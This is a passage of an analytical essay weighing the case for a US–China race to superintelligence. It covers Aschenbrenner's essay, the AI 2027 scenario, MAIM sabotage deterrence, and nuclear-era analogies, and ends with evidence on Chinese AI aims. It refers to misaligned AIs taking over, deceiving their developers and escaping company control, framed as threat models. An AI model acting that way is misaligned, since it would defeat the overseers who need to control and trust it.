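Aschenbrenner separately argues that even a short lead could be decisive. During an intelligence explosion, AI might go from roughly human-level to far better in a few months, and the better AI might shut down a rival's military by hacking it. The case for a decisive two-month lead therefore depends on weapons that need little manufacturing.

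### Where the two works part

Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously. According to a reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considers aligning superhuman AI difficult but probably doable. He thinks it might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If America were only two months ahead, he writes, it would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race "no holds barred."

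In AI 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead when the committee votes on whether to slow down, so Aschenbrenner's essay would predict the "race" ending, in which the company keeps going. Unlike the AI Futures Project, Aschenbrenner thinks the United States can avoid that position by building a much longer lead, ideally about two years. The best estimates of the real lead are four to eight months. A six-month delay would use up most or all of that, unless America's greater computing power let it make up the lost time.

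In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, researchers solve alignment after OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 for the weaker Safer-1. A company going at full speed would have no reason to make that switch. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that research on deceptive behavior in AI has weakened the case for his optimism.

A long lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants America to "cash in" part of its lead this way, whereas OpenBrain's leaders treat a growing lead as a reason to continue. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the US government would make safety a goal. They point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. A later administration might care more, but a plan that depends on who is President is a weak reason to start a race now.

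The two works also differ on what is at stake. Aschenbrenner's great fear is a permanent dictatorship, in which AI-controlled police detect every dissenter and never join a rebellion. He admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs win, so it hardly matters which country was ahead.

If a Chinese victory really would be permanent, it might be nearly as bad as a takeover, and a government could reasonably accept some risk of misalignment to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control.

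### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They accept most of the shared premises, but they oppose both an American race for superintelligence and a voluntary pause, because they think a race would provoke China and neither side would trust the other to keep to a pause. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

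MAIM starts from the position of a country whose rival is about to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has a strong reason to stop the project, and it can do so in increasingly drastic ways:

1. It spies on the developer.
2. It secretly spoils the training, using hackers or insiders.
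3. It openly attacks data centers or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already close to this situation and only need to recognize it. Protecting a project would be hard. An underground data center, for example, would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

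They also want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each step means, building large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs ordinary AI services. They intend the standoff to gain time and lead to better ways for governments to check on each other, not to last for decades.

The main objection is that the milder steps may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect large AI projects to become much more secure, partly because AIs will find and fix bugs in their developers' software. If spies and hackers can't get in, missile strikes are the only option left. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a dangerous AI was being trained there.

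Something similar happens in *AI 2027*, where the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers after the first American cyberattacks achieve little. China would have a different problem deterring OpenBrain, because by the time Agent-4 arrives, China has no spies left in the company and has to guess what is happening there.

Deterrence might also fail because nobody believes the threat, since bombing a nuclear power's data centers could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to become harder over time, as better algorithms and chips let developers do without huge data centers, which are the easiest targets. They still don't reject MAIM, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater.

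### Turning the premises against the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the case for racing to show that it is self-defeating. They find that it assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Such an advantage would require a leap too fast for others to match and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence.

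If both assumptions are true, an American project threatens China's survival just as a Chinese project threatens America's. China would then have good reason to attack American data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to avoid this:

- China might not realize what superintelligence can do. But then China isn't racing, and America doesn't need to.
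- America might keep its project secret. But the project would need enormous amounts of power and equipment, which are hard to hide.
- China might hold back because it thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants to use for safety work would also give China the most reason to attack. He sees the danger and proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal that includes a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would have to trust the promise of a country that would soon be strong enough to break it.

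If the first assumption is right, losing control of the AI would also be worse and more likely. An AI that can defeat the armed forces of a superpower can defeat those of the country that built it. To stay ahead of every rival, it would also have to improve so fast that researchers would have little time to find new ways of controlling it. The same assumption underlies their warning about dictatorship at home.

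The argument works best against people who are sure of both assumptions. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring large but not decisive advantages has less reason to fear a Chinese attack, but also less reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing for some of the same reasons, but they put more weight on safety research. Supporters of racing often argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

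They also point out that much safety research consists of testing models for danger, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. OpenBrain's tests on Agent-4 are an example.

### If the rival races anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a country that understands these dangers and still races. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds itself, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Racing is then the smaller risk. Holding back becomes the smaller risk if an agreement, or better knowledge of what China is doing, lowers the 20% estimate to below 10%.

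Supporters of racing tend to treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma but lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

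| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | With the two lower payoffs | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much trust each version requires. In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even poor monitoring could provide that much confidence.

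With the two lower payoffs, holding back is never better than racing, however confident a country is that its rival will hold back. Racing is just as good if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If racing made the rival certain to race, racing would be worth 1. Holding back would be worth more than that if it gave a better than one-in-three chance that the rival held back too.

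They think restraint would have such an effect because a country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too. But they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

Supporters of racing can still reasonably reply that an American decision to slow down wouldn't bind China, and that a country that is far ahead has more room to be careful. In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI. It considers their position already very strong, so they largely need "to avoid squandering our advantage" by helping China catch up.

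This is a better argument for protecting a lead than for racing. A government can guard model weights and restrict chip exports without rushing its own AI through safety tests. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish keeping a general technological lead over China from racing to superintelligence. A longer lead might still alarm China, but probably less if America were visibly using it to slow down.

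### Doubts about a decisive advantage

The case for racing would be much weaker if no realistic lead could be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI, but not one only slightly behind. The leader would have to get many levels ahead while its rivals were stealing its models, copying their outputs or sabotaging its data centers.

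They cite two pairs of writers who doubt that anyone could do this. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied the military effects of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up with the leader than to pull further ahead.

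An intelligence explosion could change this by taking the leader through many levels in a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen. But it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that doesn't control its AI gains no advantage from it.

James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, isn't necessarily improbable. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence. But if nobody can foresee what it could do, Aschenbrenner has no good reason to be confident that a lead of a few years would mean complete dominance.

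These doubts weaken the case for racing more than they weaken the fear of a takeover. Someone who doubts that America or China could use superintelligence to conquer the other has little reason to race, but can still worry that either might lose control of its own AI.

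## The Manhattan Project and the missile gap as analogies

Supporters and critics of an AI race both appeal to the early nuclear age. Supporters cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The commission that called in 2024 for a race to AGI took it as a model. Critics cite the same project because it continued after its rival had dropped out. They also cite the "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans believed in around 1960.

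### The race with Germany

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government started a uranium research program in April 1939. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) recounts that leading physicists warned the American President that the Nazis might be two years ahead. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

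According to the historian Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones. The Germans understood that a bomb was possible, but judged it a huge and risky effort. In mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided not to. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) adds that Hitler's advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war.

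The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final until someone had explained away the remaining signs of German interest. That November, eight months before the first American test, American investigators in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. Groves apparently remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

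Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory over the news. He had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he sailed home on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Some wanted to see whether the theory worked, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

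Few of them could have heard his argument for leaving. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets. Their chief conceded that it was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat keep his reason secret and say he was worried about his wife in Poland. (He published this account 40 years later, and Wellerstein notes that a biographer discusses other possible reasons for his departure.)

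The Manhattan Project is a rare real case of a race that continued after the rival was gone. Fear of Germany was the main motive for most of the scientists who pressed for the bomb, so it may well have been necessary to start the project, but it clearly wasn't necessary to finish it. Wellerstein describes the purpose shifting gradually from deterring a German bomb to striking first against Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

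The Manhattan Project isn't a clean test, because the United States was still fighting Japan, and Rotblat recalled Groves remarking in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. But an AI project that began as a way to beat China could acquire new purposes in the same way, and its staff might never be told that the original one no longer applied.

### What supporters can take from it

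The Manhattan Project shows that a government in a hurry can turn a recent scientific discovery into a weapon. The first test came about three years after the decision to start production, and the project used 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

Critics can fault the Manhattan Project without claiming it was foolish to start it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists agrees that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany, but argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project and delayed nuclear weapons.

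The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for keeping a lasting lead through secrecy. Soviet spies stole enough information from it to speed up the Soviet bomb, and the American monopoly lasted four years. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been.

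The leaks are also a problem for plans to race first and make AI safe later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety work at the end. Ord therefore rejects plans to put that work off until just before powerful AI arrives. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety, though less so if the lead comes from chips rather than ideas.

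### How AI differs from a bomb

The government controlled the Manhattan Project from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI. The project is therefore a weaker template for a state AI effort, which would have to take over or direct the companies' existing work. But this difference strengthens the critics' warning that the work could continue even without a rival, as it did at the wartime laboratory. AI companies would have even more reason to continue, because they have profits to pursue and investors and customers who want the work to go on.

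AI also has far more civilian uses than an atomic bomb, which has almost none. Hendrycks and colleagues still prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, because they also have both peaceful and catastrophic uses. This comparison is reasonable for the dangers but less helpful for deciding what to stop, since a government can give up a weapon more easily than a technology that much of its economy relies on.

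The race to build the atomic bomb had an obvious finish line, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as if it had one too. The Lowy Institute argues that Chinese companies would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, just as the Soviet Union followed with its own bomb. According to Katzke and Futerman, the case for racing assumes a sudden leap in AI. Such a leap would be something like a finish line, but the comparison fails if AI improves gradually.

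Finally, a bomb has no goals of its own. The Manhattan Project's leaders could worry about who would use it and against whom, but not about whether it would lie to them. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the weapon itself. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. A Manhattan Project for AI could therefore succeed in building the technology first and still end in a takeover.

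### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence could monitor the tests but couldn't tell how many missiles the Soviets were producing or where they were putting them. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him.

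The main figures come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and two intelligence estimates published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

| Date of estimate | Soviet force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers now, 75–125 by mid-1963 |
| October 1963 | 105–120 launchers on October 1, 1963 |

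The February 1960 forecast was more than five times too high, and it had changed little by the presidential election that November. John F. Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for the gap and made it a major campaign issue, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an official's recollection. Press reports at the time credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers and the United States with none. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, concluded that the United States was in fact ahead by 1961 and probably by 1959.

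(The Bulletin article repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet missiles. The declassified text of the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* has 10 to 25 launchers, though the CIA's history considers even this somewhat high.)

Self-interest explains part of the error. In 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. But even 50 was at least twice the true number, so all three services overestimated. The estimators also had little evidence, and they reasoned that failing to find missiles didn't prove there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany.

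Better photographs settled the question of whether there was a missile gap. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. By the summer of 1961, the pictures showed that many suspected missile sites weren't missile sites.

### An "AI gap"?

RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among the modern successors to the missile gap, along with gaps in hypersonic missiles and cobalt. The Bulletin article develops the comparison by warning against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to build something because it wrongly believes a rival is doing so. It cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are easy to fake and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has.

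If the missile gap analogy holds, we would expect Americans to overestimate China, the loudest warnings to come from people who benefit, and an American build-up to provoke the Chinese race it was meant to answer.

The analogy fits best in its account of interested parties. Rendall and colleagues compare lobbying by technology companies with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar charge, that many promoters of the race benefit through investments and looser regulation. But a claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and people who don't benefit can also be wrong, as the Army and Navy figures show.

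The American build-up may have enlarged the Soviet one, but it probably didn't cause it. The Soviet force grew to more than 100 launchers by late 1963, after the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs. But the September 1961 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers and had been working on better missiles since about 1958. It also predicted that American deployments would influence later Soviet force goals.

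The missile gap comparison seems to fail on overestimation. In 1960 nobody in Washington could inspect a Soviet missile, whereas anyone can now download many of China's best AI models and test them. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February to a majority in September. Popularity doesn't measure ability, but the tests that put Chinese models several months behind American ones also indicate a strong industry. A fivefold error about these models is hard to imagine. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but doubts that it has a finish line or a permanent winner.

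Americans could still be wrong about what China wants, which was partly their mistake in both historical cases. Germany had capable physicists but chose not to try to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had a working ICBM but decided to deploy only a few, because the missile was cumbersome and a better one was on the way. In each case Americans saw what the rival could do and assumed it was doing what they would have done in its place. China's visible success in AI does not prevent that mistake, and may even encourage it.

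A secret Chinese project to build superintelligence would also be hard to rule out, because satellite pictures don't show what a data center is training. Officials who demanded proof that no such project existed would be in the same position as Groves, and could justify racing indefinitely.

### The space race and arms control

Hatz describes a 2022 study by Barnhart that uses the race to the Moon to show how prestige can drive competition in technology. The nuclear comparisons tend to leave out this motive. A government that doubted superintelligence would bring military dominance might still want to build it first out of national pride, and evidence that its rival posed no threat wouldn't remove that motive.

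The history of nuclear arms control suggests that a country may reject a deal offered by a dominant rival. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a deal once America is clearly winning looks more like the Baruch Plan than the later treaty.

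Yang thinks the Washington–Moscow hotline, the best-known model for crisis management, also only partly fits AI. Only a few governments hold nuclear weapons, and they keep them in known places under chains of command, but most AI risk isn't confined in that way.

### How much history can prove

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the practice, despite the large differences between the technologies. Past cases supply concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and they make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz also reports the researchers' own cautions that there was only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it to see how different choices would have turned out.

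The lesson also depends on which case is chosen. Houghton recounts in a dissertation on American scientific intelligence that the Soviet bomb arrived almost four years before American experts expected it. Someone who remembers only that case will conclude that rivals are usually stronger than they look, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the missile gap alone.

These cases are most useful for rebutting claims that something could never happen. They show that well-informed analysts can overestimate a rival several times over, and that a project can outlive the threat that justified it. They don't show how likely either is today. Judging whether China is racing to superintelligence requires evidence about China, which the number of Soviet launchers in 1961 doesn't provide.

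## China in the scenarios and in the evidence

In *AI 2027*, China commits fully to the race to AGI in mid-2026, in a chapter titled "China Wakes Up". Until then, the Chinese leader has avoided a big push into AI because he is suspicious of software companies and would rather build up manufacturing than follow America into "post-industrial decadence". He changes course after hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race.

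Part of the case against an American pause rests on the assumption that real Chinese leaders have changed their minds in the same way, or soon will.

### A rival that is always behind

Once the leader has changed his mind, nearly everything China does in the story follows from being behind. It nationalizes AI research, smuggles banned chips and steals a model, but it still can't close the gap. As early as mid-2026, Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips. By August 2027 the hawks are again urging action against Taiwan, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. The doves would rather try harder to steal OpenBrain's model weights, perhaps by getting people inside a data center.

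Yet China is also the first to ask for arms control. In August, American diplomats are still working out what a treaty might look like, and Chinese overtures to them "lead nowhere". China wants to call off the race because it is afraid of losing. In October, it joins European and other governments in demanding a pause, while Chinese and Russian propaganda bots stir up American opposition to AI. An American official could reasonably suspect a trick but would struggle to confirm it or rule it out, because a trailing country would make the same offer whether or not it meant to keep its word.

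Few of the Chinese characters have motives of their own. The leader has tastes and suspicions, but the hawks and doves only argue their positions and the spies only carry out their work. The American characters also include safety researchers, a whistleblower, a chief executive who feigns neutrality, and a President who worries that AIs might flatter and betray him as people have. Up to the October vote, nobody at DeepCent says whether they think its AI is safe. In the slowdown ending, the company doesn't start to suspect its AI until January 2028, and China's leaders later trust a misaligned successor with their army.

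The committee fears handing the lead to someone less careful, and the story includes such a rival without showing the people who make it less careful. When Chinese leaders reason about superintelligence, the story has them reach "many of the same conclusions" as the Americans. That may be right, but Americans also assumed that German physicists and Soviet missile planners thought as they did.

Özcan and colleagues treat the two countries more evenly. In their EthosAI story, both leaders refuse a full ban for the same reason, and in *Arms Race* both countries neglect safety, although the thieves are again Chinese. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, DeepCent's staff are cautious only once, when they suspect that the model they have stolen is an American trick.

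### Chinese readers of *AI 2027*

Anyone in mainland China can open the *AI 2027* website, and many Chinese readers have met the story through summaries. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, analyzed 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays: *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and an essay on AI's risks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. More than 20 of the sources covered *AI 2027*, and Duff thinks they probably reached over a million readers. (Interest in *Situational Awareness* revived about a year after publication because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.)

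Most of the coverage was respectful, and in 85% of the sources the writer took no position on the essay's claims. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is central to all four essays. For *AI 2027*, the share was 60%.

AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, cut everything about China from its timeline of the scenario. A clip posted on the video site Bilibili contains the first 46 minutes of a long interview with two of the scenario's writers and ends well before they discuss racing China. A columnist on Tencent News left out the rivalry but kept the chapter title about China waking up, and joked that the country had surely woken up ahead of schedule.

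Duff cites and largely agrees with an earlier look at the first days of coverage, which attributed the gaps to self-censorship. The original is freely available and some accounts discuss the rivalry openly, so writers and editors probably made the cuts themselves. They may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

AI Era's timeline, without the rival, still describes how an AI gains power but no longer explains why nobody stops it. Its readers could learn to worry about misalignment without learning that many Americans think they are racing China. Duff welcomes the worry about misalignment, since Chinese developers who have read about loss of control are less likely to cause it by accident.

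Duff also concludes that the Chinese state has no coherent narrative about AI on this scale. A government that had staked everything on reaching AGI first would probably take more interest in how its media described the race. This is only weak evidence against such a commitment, because readers of technology news don't set policy, and a government with a secret project might prefer that nobody discussed it.

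### Four meanings of the race

Someone who says that China is racing America to superintelligence could mean any of these things:

- Chinese companies and officials are competing with America in AI.
- Chinese developers want to build AGI.
- Chinese leaders want superintelligence so that they can dominate other countries.
- The Chinese state is centralizing its AI effort to get there.

A takeover scenario doesn't need everything on the list. If a Chinese company is trying to build AGI and might lose control of it, American officials have a reason to worry about who is ahead, even if the company only wants to make money. The fear that China would use its lead to rule everyone else makes sense only if its leaders want to do that, or would do it once they could. An official weighing a pause should therefore consider the two fears separately, because evidence that reduces one may not reduce the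 other.

### AI Plus and the chips China turned down

China is clearly competing in AI. The journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about."

Chinese leaders' goals for AI are less like the scenario. Sheehan identifies the AI Plus plan as China's biggest AI policy of recent years. It aims to add AI to activities such as manufacturing and scientific research. He says Americans treat every safety incident or mathematical result as a clue to how close AGI is. Safety researchers have long been drawn to the conclusion that it is close, whereas China's political leaders look at each new piece of evidence without that conclusion in mind.

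In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader gives up his hope of focusing on manufacturing when he commits to AI. China's actual AI Plus policy promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, so under it he wouldn't have to choose between the two.

Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, describes the difference using a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch hares alone. He thinks America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting good-enough AI into factories and hospitals and supplying cheap models abroad. Collecting hares is a good description of AI Plus, but the game doesn't quite fit the race, because neither hunter can catch the stag alone and the fear behind the race is that one company could build superintelligence alone.

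Focusing on using AI doesn't protect a country from an AI takeover. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. In AI 2027, Agent-5 needs a year of special economic zones to gain that kind of industrial capacity. If a country had already put AI in charge of its factories, a misaligned AI built anywhere could have much of that capacity available from the start.

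The United States also spends far more than China on AI infrastructure. American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, according to Graylin, and China's build-out is a fraction of that size. Chip shortages explain only part of the difference. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies seek its approval to buy them. Remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that China had bought none by the spring of 2026.

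In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders scramble for every chip they can get. In reality, they have discouraged their companies from buying better foreign chips and pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. They would hardly have discouraged those purchases if they believed the next year would decide the balance of power. More likely, they expect a long contest and want an industry that doesn't depend on America. That strategy is a serious form of competition, but it is poorly suited to a short race.

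### What Chinese developers say they want

Sceptics accept that China competes in AI but doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the best known, titled his 2025 paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. For a long time, several specialists went further, insisting that neither China's government nor its developers were devoting much money or computing power to AGI.

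That is now hard to defend as a description of the companies. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that revealed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and that other developers talk on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a loop. Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously.

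*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports more such remarks from the autumn. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call L5 AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help.

Founders have good reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, and they can easily state a goal without pursuing it. But we have much the same kind of evidence for American companies' aims, and few people doubt that OpenAI wants to build AGI. Anyone who discounts Liang's words has to explain what Chinese developers would be doing differently if they meant them. They would probably spend more on chips, but chips are hard for them to get.

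The AGI they have in mind may still differ from OpenBrain's. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden intelligence explosion inside a data center. Qian suggests that each side imagines a future built from what it already has: robots and factories in China, and chips in the United States. If the Chinese scientists are right, a two-month lead would matter very little, because robots can't practise at 50 times human speed.

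jacquesthibs gets the impression from Chinese AI companies' public statements that they have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they would work hard to match OpenBrain's models while underestimating what those models might do to them.

Chorzempa also says that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. In *AI 2027*, however, OpenBrain has no alignment solution to copy at the time of the October vote. A follower could therefore end up with a model as capable as Agent-4 and nobody responsible for its safety. On the other hand, a follower has less to gain from an American pause.

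### Superintelligence for dominance

There is much less evidence that Chinese leaders want superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Some of the strongest statements on the subject come from Americans and concern what China could do. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could wreck American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan thinks the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. But he doubts that superintelligence would give either of them a decisive advantage, and reports that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept.

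Chinese officials talk more about dangers at home. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay warning that AI could be an immediate threat to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) described Beijing's nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart before a rogue AI could.

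A government with that fear has two reasons to keep AI under tight control, and only one of them concerns misalignment. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. This is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for *anquan* may want models that stay under human control or models that never criticize the Party.

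Some Chinese writing is explicitly about superintelligence. In February, China Daily interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued that safety should come first (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). The headline continued "Better slow than sorry", though an editor's note said the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. In June, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report on the risks of artificial superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026). Its contributors included people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national standards institute. So educated Chinese readers know the concept, and some of the people closest to government discuss it as a danger.

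Chinese academics also reject the American description of the contest. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls the race narrative misleading and says it puts speed before safety. This is weak evidence about China's intentions, since scholars there would probably say the same if the state were racing. She also warns that in a climate of distrust, one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. That risk gives Beijing a selfish reason to care about American misalignment, because an AI that escaped from a company like OpenBrain could do its first damage in China.

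None of this shows what Chinese leaders would do if one of their companies built a superintelligence. A government can use an advantage that it never planned to seek, and the Party already values technology that helps it watch its citizens. It is therefore reasonable to worry that China would be tempted to use a superintelligence to dominate other countries, but there is little evidence that its current policy is to seek such dominance. Anyone whose plan to race depends on China seeking dominance should give that a probability well below one.

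### A crowd of companies

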